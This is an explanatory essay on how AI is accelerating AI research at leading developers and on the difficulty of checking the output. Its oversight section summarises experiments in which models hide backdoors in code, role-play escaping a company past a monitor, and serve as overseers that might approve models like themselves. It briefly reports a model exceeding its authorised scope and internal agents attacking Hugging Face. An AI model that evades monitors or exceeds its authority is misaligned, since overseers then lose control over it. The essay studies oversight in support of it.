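| Anthropic | Staff report being 12 times as productive | Index scores rise 1.9 times as fast |
| OpenAI | 124 times the tokens per researcher | 1.6 times the experiments per researcher |
| Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Up to 2.8 times the coding activity | 1.3 times the releases |

The rows measure different things over different periods, so they don't establish a typical ratio of effort to progress. But they all indicate that measuring progress by tokens, lines of code or a worker's sense of speed will probably overestimate it.

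The results columns, on the other hand, could understate how much AI has helped. Researchers may learn more from an experiment they plan using thousands of pages of AI analysis than from one they plan in a hurry, and a count of experiments wouldn't reflect this. OpenAI's agents also use tokens for work other than experiments, such as tidying code.

Outsiders can also track AI companies' revenue, but growth in the combined total can mislead. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an 8-fold annual rate in the part of 2026 he had data for. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined growth speeds up even if neither company's growth does.

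### How a 12-fold gain could double the pace

An engineer can honestly report that AI makes her 12 times as productive when this is true of only part of her job. Suppose she hands an agent a task that would have taken her six hours, and spends half an hour giving instructions and reading the result. She is 12 times as productive on that task. But she may spend the rest of her week deciding what to build, talking to colleagues and waiting for experiments, and AI may help much less with those.

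Under Amdahl's law, a 12-fold gain on 55% of the work gives

overall speed-up = 1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) = 2.02

which is close to METR's estimate for the company. With the sixfold gain that staff had reported earlier, the result would be 1.85. Doubling the reported gain therefore adds only about 9% to the overall pace, which may explain how staff could feel a huge change between two models while the index shows a much smaller one.

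This is only an illustration, because 55% is just the share that gives an answer near two. A threefold gain on 75% of the work would also double the pace, and so would a twofold gain on all of it. The polls asked people about their work as a whole. If METR is right, AI did not cause all of the measured acceleration. The law also ignores any gain from choosing better experiments.

When the stages of a job run at the same time, speeding up one of them can help even less. Imagine a team that can write 10 programs a week and review 15. If AI lets it write four times as fast, it could write 40 a week but would finish only 15, because it can't review more than that. The team's output would rise by half, even though every programmer would correctly report writing four times as fast.

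After Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from an earlier Mythos model, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a stricter way to interpret such claims. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a hypothetical choice for the company. Anthropic could keep its AI tools, or give them up and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. If the gain is fourfold in this sense, Anthropic should value the two options equally. The writer thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was worth that much.

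A more optimistic calculation starts from the eightfold rise in code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models, all of which implied that each researcher's effective output had more than doubled. He assumed that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. He described the conclusion as his own opinion and said that others at METR disagreed.

One common formula shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose research output is proportional to

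code^0.4 × other work^0.6

Eight times as much useful code then multiplies output by 2.3. If half the code is padding, useful code has risen only fourfold and output rises by a factor of 1.7. Anthropic itself considers the eightfold figure an overstatement, so Kwa's result is better read as an estimate that assumes the new code is as good as the old. A twofold gain for each researcher also may not double the company's pace, because researchers share a limited supply of chips.

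### When developers felt faster but were slower

In 2025, METR tested how well people judge their own speed. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of the study, by Joel Becker and colleagues. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

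The programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

The trial gives strong reason to distrust self-reports, since the same people gave the estimates and did the timed work, and they were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. It is poor evidence about the tools of late 2026, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet on code they already knew very well. METR (2025) described the result as a snapshot of one setting in early 2025.

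Later tools appear to help. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated a "speedup" of −18% for programmers who had taken part in the original study and −4% for new recruits. The minus signs evidently mean less time taken, since METR concluded that AI from late 2025 had probably made such programmers faster. The 100-minute job would then take the first group 82 minutes and the second 96. Both confidence intervals included slowdowns of up to 9%, so AI may still have slowed either group slightly.

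Selection bias makes even these numbers doubtful. Programmers who depend on AI may refuse to join a study that could make them work without it, or may withhold the tasks where it helps most. That leaves the people and tasks that gain least from AI. METR said the true speed-up could be much higher among the people missing from its study, and began to redesign it. Trials that require people to work without AI get harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

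Surveys avoid that difficulty but again depend on people's judgement. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its risk report of February 2026. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

In its own survey that spring, METR asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produced. METR (2026) calls the survey "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. Speed and value can differ a great deal. Someone who uses AI to draw ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast, but produces hardly any more value if only the first chart was worth having.

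Subtracting a fixed error based on the 2025 trial would not correct the 12-fold figure. Programmers in the trial misjudged AI's effect on their task time by 39 percentage points, which was enough to make a slowdown seem like a speedup. An error of that size could not by itself make a slowdown seem like a 12-fold gain, so Anthropic's staff are probably faster with AI, but their own impressions can't establish by how much.

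### What people still do

AI assists Anthropic's researchers more than it replaces them. Staff told METR that work AI did entirely on its own was not the main source of the acceleration, though there were signs that such work would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Anthropic uses an index to track how people and AI divide its AI research and development. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work Claude leads, and they lead the rest, although AI may do much of the typing there. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a weakness the models share could affect both the work and its rating.

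OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out a well-defined research task that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

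"Intern" therefore describes what the system can achieve with help. If a person has to step in at an unpredictable moment, someone must stay available and understand the task well enough to correct it, so the developer saves less labour than the task's length suggests. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That would be a larger change than handling longer tasks, because a researcher also decides which tasks are worth doing.

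Some forecasters expect AI to automate the rest of the work soon. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and will plausibly have automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Cotra's argument depends mostly on the speedup compounding. If the arrival of coding agents doubled the pace of development, the pace could double again as they improve, or it could stay at its new level until AI learns to do something else, and one doubling is consistent with both.

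Todd's extrapolation has a similar weakness. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August would put Claude's share at 51% the following February. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, which often describes the spread of a new technology, would put it at 92%. On either path, the share could also level off early, because the work that people keep longest is likely to include choosing research goals, where Claude is still weak.

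## Checking work that people did not do and may not understand

People at Anthropic still supervise the research that Claude leads, so they have to judge work they did not do. They may not have time to read all of it, or they may read it all and still not know whether it is right. More reviewers would help with a backlog of ordinary code, but not with a proof that none of them can follow.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to become a problem long before its difficulty does. If they are right, a developer could lose track of what a system is doing even if the system is no smarter than the developer's staff, because it works fast and runs in many copies.

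### When checking is easier than producing

A sudoku that takes half an hour to solve takes a minute or two to check. The checker only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 requires a search, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. In both cases, the checker doesn't need to know how the solver found the answer. Developers could therefore rely on answers of this kind from a system far more capable than they are.

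A claim that something does not exist is much harder to check. A delivery company can add up the length of a route in seconds, but it can't as easily confirm that no shorter route exists. It is similarly hard to confirm that software has no hidden flaws, because a flaw may appear on only one input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. Reading the code may be quicker, but the reader has to understand it well enough to notice what its author concealed. A formal proof can cover every input if someone has stated exactly what the program should do.

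Often nobody can state exactly what conditions a piece of work must meet. A manager who asks for a good research plan has no checklist for one, and two competent reviewers may disagree about the same plan. Other results, such as whether software is easy to maintain, may take years to appear, and even a more intelligent reviewer would still have to wait to observe them.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

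On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to the internal model that had produced the company's Navier–Stokes solution a month earlier. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

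Each result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. It reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%.

If a specialist needed two weeks of full-time work to check one family, checking all 372 would take one person about 15 years. The computing took about 1,100 hours in total, and OpenAI could run many problems at once. Sharing the checking among many people would make it faster, but only a few specialists may be able to check any given result, and they have other work.

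### What Lean guarantees

A computer can do some of this checking. About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof works like this:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean, with an exact definition of every term.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof in the same language.
3. Lean checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

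An author can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", and Lean will accept it provisionally. A complete proof must contain no such gaps and no extra axioms.

If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal theorem follows from the axioms. The reader doesn't have to trust the author or understand the argument, so Lean can check a proof from a system that reasons better than anyone on the developer's staff. It is also fast. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the Navier–Stokes solution took 88 hours to find and 17 hours to formalise and verify.

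People still have to check that the formal theorem means what they intended. Fermat's last theorem implies that no positive whole numbers satisfy x³ + y³ = z³. If someone wrote this in Lean but forgot to require positive numbers, Lean would accept 0³ + 1³ = 1³ as a disproof. Comparing a statement with its formal version is usually far less work than checking a proof of several hundred pages. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

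A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument for a true statement, that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The argument incorrectly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the expression equals 1, but this product equals −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who took that as a check on the written argument would have wrongly believed the argument was correct.

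Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four more derivatives of a function than the result contains, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. The Lean version is therefore weaker, and its proof uses a different infinite series. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether the paper is wrong.

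Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. In that case the theorem still holds, but mathematicians who want to learn the method can't rely on the paper. They were still trying to follow it nearly two months after the announcement.

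Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from comparing one short theorem with its Lean version, but it is a reason to doubt that a program could do so reliably for every text.

### The manuscripts without a Lean proof

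OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that the company took responsibility for their correctness. For the October collection, however, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

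OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. According to Mint, OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

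Those 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the collection, but the actual error rate may differ. Nobody could have read all 722 closely in a few days, so the figure depends on where people happened to look. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs without a Lean version.

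Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, which would help people judge the solutions it claims. If the model truly solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote convincing but false proofs for just 2% of the other 3,700, then 74 of its 374 claimed solutions, about a fifth, would be wrong. A model can therefore produce an unreliable collection even if it writes false proofs for very few of the problems it attempts, because those proofs are counted as solutions while its known failures are left out.

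Some experts couldn't understand the papers well enough to look for errors. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee said a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He told her that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University was similarly harsh about some of the texts, though Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better.

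Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about the results, and it called at least one of the prominent ones a serious hallucination. That verdict alone doesn't show whether the older model found a real fault or failed to follow an argument beyond its ability.

So the collection was too large to read, and parts of it were also too hard to follow. Better writing would help with both problems, and OpenAI has promised clearer exposition in future releases. It is also paying for workshops on major AI results. The independent advisory group it consulted called the release the start of a process and said people need time to understand the work, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

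### Testing whether staff understand their own work

Most of an AI developer's output is code and experiments, for which nobody has a complete formal specification. The traditional check is code review, in which a second programmer reads a proposed change before it is added to the project. Bodkin and colleagues measured code review in more than 2,000 open-source AI projects.

Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output grew 2.8-fold. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the rest. If reviewers had written as many comments as before on 2.8 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. Reviewers may therefore be giving roughly as much attention in total as they did in 2024, but spreading it over far more code.

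People review the smallest share of changes, fewer than 30%, from accounts that submit hundreds a quarter with automated tools. They review about 80% of other changes that show no signs of AI use. These numbers don't measure whether reviewers understand the changes, and companies may work differently from open-source projects. But some staff at the companies describe something similar. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore.

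They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at finding faults. A reviewer who relies on AI for everyday work may therefore become less able to check what the AI produces.

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", which test the people responsible for a piece of research and not only the research itself:

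1. Independent auditors work inside the company and follow its research. They choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. Some choices are random and others respond to warning signs.
2. The auditors study the code, results and records before they notify the people responsible.
3. They then call those people to a meeting at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes. As in the oral examination of a thesis, the staff explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use software to display their work, but not AI to answer the questions.
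4. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.

At least one person present must be able to explain each important part. They must have understood it when they approved it, so a team can't pass by studying the code the night before. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since researchers in general can't.

After a failure, the team would stop developing the contribution, and the company would pause the release of every system that depends on it, including releases for internal use, until the auditors confirm that staff understand what they previously did not. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected systems. Individual staff would not face discipline, because that would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

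Auditors could examine only a small sample. If a share f of all contributions would fail and the auditors choose n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

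Auditors who checked 17 randomly chosen contributions every three months would almost certainly notice if staff no longer understood a quarter of their work. They would probably miss a single disastrous misunderstanding among a thousand contributions, because the chance of choosing that contribution is 1.7%. Auditors who follow warning signs should do better, but nobody knows by how much.

No company has tried the scheme, and Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot without binding penalties. Auditors might also be reluctant to fail a company that pays them or controls their access. A more basic limitation is that people can understand a design thoroughly and still miss its flaw. The audits would show whether staff can check the work, which is necessary for human oversight, but not whether the work is right.

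The scheme would also slow development more than one would expect from the number of audits. Since auditors might choose any contribution, staff would have to understand all of them. Research that no one on the staff could understand would fail an audit even if it was good, so a developer that followed the rule could not advance much faster than its staff could learn.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

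If the work is too difficult for the staff, more time to read it may not help. Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game in which a strong player, Houdini, tries to get past a usually weaker one, the Guard.

They had language models of varying ability play both roles and recorded who won. From the results, they gave each model one Elo rating as Houdini and another as Guard. They used each model's rating on the Arena leaderboard as the measure of its general ability.

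They expected skill at any one game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below a minimum ability g₁, a player can't play at all, and small improvements make no difference, as with a toddler at a chessboard. Above g₁, skill rises with general ability. At a higher level g₂ the player has mastered the game, and being cleverer no longer helps. If E₁ is the rating on the lower plateau and α is the slope between the plateaus, then

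- skill = E₁ when g is below g₁
- skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- skill = E₁ + α(g₂ − g₁) when g is above g₂

A model that gains 100 points of general ability gains 200 points at the game if the slope is 2, but only 10 if the slope is 0.1.

Engels and colleagues tested this with a counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then stopping at 6, 11 and 16. Weak models played badly, better ones improved with general ability, and the best found the winning method, after which more ability didn't help. In such games, as in noughts and crosses, a more intelligent opponent has no advantage over an overseer who has mastered the game.

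They then studied four games that resemble oversight more closely. The last column gives the Guard's estimated chance of success when Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What happens | Effect of greater general ability | Guard's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two models argue for opposite answers, and the Guard judges | Judges improve, debaters hardly do | 51.7% |
| Mafia | A hidden Mafia player eliminates villagers, who try to identify it by discussion and voting | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
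| Backdoor Code | Houdini hides a flaw in a program, and the Guard inspects it | Both sides improve, Houdini faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | An AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it | Monitors improve, escapers hardly do | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher success rate than the other games because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. At this gap, the judge did less than two percentage points better than guessing. In the other games, a Guard acting at random would almost never win, so even a 10% success rate requires some skill. A 400-point gap is large, though, since Arena voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven.

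Attackers improved faster than defenders in Backdoor Code, which makes it appear to be the most worrying game. A hidden flaw succeeded only if the program still passed its original tests, gave a wrong output on an input that Houdini chose, and escaped the Guard's notice. Stronger models did better mainly because more of their flawed programs worked as intended. Among the programs that worked, the stronger models' flaws were no harder to detect, so the result is less alarming than it first appears.

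### One overseer vouching for the next

A developer may be able to check a much stronger model in steps. It would use a model it trusts to check a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passed, it would become the trusted overseer and check the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The percentages in the table are already based on the best number of steps for each game.

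Suppose that the final model is D points above the first overseer in general ability and that the developer covers this distance in n equal steps. Suppose also that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that a Guard has an advantage of A points over a Houdini of equal general ability. The chance that every step succeeds is then

[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n

Smaller steps make each check easier, but every additional check is another opportunity to fail. For a total gap of 800 points, the formula gives the following chances:

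| Guard's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% |

Nesting improves oversight a great deal when checking is much easier than deceiving the checker, but otherwise makes it slightly worse. Developers should therefore design checks that give the overseer an initial advantage, for example by requiring a Lean proof instead of a persuasive explanation.

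Even the best figure in this table may not be good enough for repeated use. If a developer had an 88% chance of success with each new generation and could not recover from a failure, its chance of succeeding with all of the first five generations would be about 53%.

The formula also treats the steps as independent. Models from the same developer may share blind spots, and an untrustworthy overseer that had passed its own check might approve others like itself. One early mistake could then make the whole chain fail. Engels and colleagues played only single steps and calculated the results of longer chains, so their experiments do not test whether the steps are independent.

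### From language models to people

These percentages do not estimate how often people would fail to control a stronger AI system. The models acted deceptively only because researchers told them to, and in the wargames another model judged whether the escape had worked. Role-playing an escape is also much easier than carrying one out. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that an Arena rating is an imperfect measure of general ability.

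Human overseers could do better or worse than the Guards. Many of the hidden flaws in the Backdoor Code game would have been obvious to a person. A developer can also test a program over several days, ask other experts, or shut down a system it doesn't trust, none of which the Guards could do. But a real system might deceive its overseers only when it had a good chance of success, while the models in the game had to try every time.

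Nobody can simply place a person on the curves either, because people's and models' abilities are so uneven.

The games can show that the same difference in general ability may matter a great deal for one kind of check and hardly at all for another. Developers can also use them to measure, before relying on a method, whether the overseer or the system it oversees gains more from greater ability. Which of the two gains more seems more likely to carry over to people than any of the percentages.

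### Earlier experiments with weak supervisors

In the earliest of three well-known studies, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) asked non-experts to answer exam questions and questions about long texts that they had little time to read. People who discussed the questions with an unreliable chatbot did better than the chatbot alone and better than people working without it. The result was encouraging, but the chatbot's mistakes were not attempts to mislead anyone.

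Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a weak model. They trained a strong model, GPT-4, on answers from a much weaker one in the class of GPT-2. If the strong model had merely copied its teacher, it would have ended up no better. They measured the result as

share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best possible student − teacher)

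where the best possible student is the same strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 80% and the best possible student 90%, the student has recovered two-thirds of the gap. On language tasks, their best method often brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5, though results were poorer when they trained models to predict which answers people would prefer.

A student can outperform its teacher in this way because it already knows a good deal and partly ignores the teacher's random mistakes. It is less likely to ignore mistakes that follow a pattern, since it can learn the pattern. If people consistently reward confident but wrong explanations, a strong model may learn to produce them.

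*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) compared ways for a weak model to judge strong ones. Judges were more accurate after a debate between two models than after hearing from a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer. The advantage of debate over judging without help was largest when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, and was mixed on other tasks.

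Later work has done more to show when such methods fail than to make them dependable. In Engels and colleagues' debates on a test of common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained almost nothing. On another set of questions, neither side's ability made much difference. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) had weaker overseers hold a stronger agent close to a chosen rate of violations, but their method needs someone to find out afterwards whether each action did harm. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using this kind of scalable oversight in its regular work.

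In all three early studies, the researchers knew the correct answers and could see how well the weak supervisor had done. A developer whose system had surpassed every human expert would not know the answers and would have to assume that a method that worked on known problems also worked on new ones.

### When checking is slow

When a developer's AI agents produce work faster than people can check it, the developer can wait for people to check it all, have them check a sample, have AI check it, or go ahead without checking. Suppose the agents propose 1,000 changes a week, 20 of which have a serious flaw. Staff can examine 100 changes a week and catch every flaw in those, while an AI reviewer examines all 1,000 and catches 90% of the flaws without raising false alarms.

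| Choice | Changes used each week | Serious flaws among them |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for staff to check every change | 98 | 0 |
| Check a random 100 and use the rest | 998 | 18 |
| Let AI check all of them | 982 | 2 |
| Go ahead unchecked | 1,000 | 20 |

Waiting is the safest choice, but 900 unchecked changes are added to the queue each week. OpenAI has chosen to wait in at least one case. On 26 October 2026, it announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium Problem. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI is holding back the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Waiting is easier to accept for a proof that nobody urgently needs than for a change that would improve the company's next model.

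Checking a sample removes few flaws, but it shows the developer roughly how common they are. In the example, staff would find about two flaws in every hundred changes they checked, and could then decide whether to continue. Sampling slows the work only if a bad result stops it, as a failed comprehension audit would.

AI checking looks best in the table if the reviewer really catches 90% of flaws, which is difficult to establish. At that rate, only two of the 982 changes it passed would be flawed, so staff who checked 100 of them at random each week would find a flaw in about one week in five. If the reviewer shared the blind spots of the agents that wrote the code, it might catch only half of the flaws and let ten through. This danger is greatest when one copy of a model reviews another's work. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who says staff have little choice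 but to ask one Astra to read another's output.

The developer can reduce this danger by asking the AI reviewer for evidence that people can check. When Bastounis and colleagues pointed GPT-6 Astra to the suspect lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper, it reported the difference between four and five derivatives in under three and a half minutes, with page and line numbers. A mathematician could then confirm the difference without searching through the code. A report of no errors would have been much harder to confirm.

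Using work without checking it can be reasonable when mistakes are easy to reverse. OpenAI, for example, could withdraw three manuscripts in a day. But if a flawed experiment or dataset has shaped a new model, the developer may have to retrain it, or may not notice the flaw at all.

A developer can combine these choices, for instance by waiting for a person to approve the riskiest changes and leaving the rest to AI reviewers. Only waiting keeps the work at a human pace. Under the other three, agents' work goes into use almost as fast as they produce it, including work that nobody on the staff has read.

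## Release, adoption and human reaction time

A developer's staff can use their agents' work minutes after the agents finish it. Everyone else has to wait for the developer to release the model and then fit it into existing ways of working. These steps limit how many people and organisations a system affects. It is less obvious that they limit its capability, since a model has the same abilities the day before its release as the day after.

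### Holding back part of a model

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a few users first and more people later, or gives the public a version that refuses certain requests. OpenAI did both with GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous abilities, a model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

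On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The release began two days later, 27 days after the first warning. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners, whom OpenAI called "alpha testers", would get the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to extend access next through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work.

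These restrictions reduce what most customers can do with Astra. OpenAI still has the same model, so the gap between Astra and its developer is unchanged.

OpenAI dropped a public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Withholding a model from customers prevents them from misusing it, but the model may still exceed its authority while working for the developer's own staff.

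Delaying a release can still slow development of the next model indirectly, because sales help pay for chips and customers report faults that the developer's tests missed. According to Fortune, OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Long delays would therefore be expensive, so the company has a reason to avoid them.

### Models at work before their release

The three newest models covered in METR's November report on Anthropic finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October, according to The Indian Express. METR described all three as still unreleased on 5 November, at least 97 days after the first finished training. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would make as much progress in those 97 days as it used to make in six months.

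Staff were already using the company's most capable internal model in their research, so the wait for a release did little to slow the feedback loop between better models and faster research. Companies can also run their models on a much larger scale than customers can. thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's informal estimate that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much computing power with their models as ordinary users do.

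Internal use also creates risks that a pre-release check would catch too late. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* therefore examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used agents internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text, and information about how it monitored them. METR designed the exercise to happen at regular intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

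The arrangement was voluntary, and any participant could have left without the public knowing, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, partly to preserve its working relationships with the companies. But it did not need their approval to publish the report, unlike in some of its earlier work.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face, so no rule about which customers may use a model would have prevented the attack.

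### The argument from slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces a new method or ability, application turns it into a useful product, and adoption spreads the product through society. In an example from Jotwell, where legal scholars review recent work, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an application, and adoption means persuading law firms to use the tool throughout their work.

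A better model doesn't automatically make a better product. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on the essay of the same name, Narayanan describes a big gap between the two and points out that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. A model might answer 95% of legal questions correctly and still save a lawyer no time if she has to check every answer to find the wrong ones.

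Safety rules slow adoption where mistakes are serious. A hospital must show that a diagnostic tool works on its own patients, and a regulator may have to approve it first. BasisPoint Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* summarises the essay's evidence that adoption is slow in such fields, where many systems still use decades-old statistical methods.

Organisational habits can delay adoption even where no rule does. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work. Similarly, a company that adds AI to a procedure designed for people may gain little until it redesigns the procedure, which means retraining staff and deciding who answers for mistakes. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, adds that adoption depends on infrastructure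 and economic conditions. These obstacles resemble the human constraints on Amodei's list of limiting factors.

### Firms, consumers and developers

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. About 18% did in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. The share rose by half a percentage point a month. At that rate, half of all firms would be using AI by early 2031.

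METR's time horizon for the best models would have nearly quadrupled over the same eight months if it had kept doubling every 129 days. The two figures measure different things, but they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that abilities can improve much faster than organisations adopt them.

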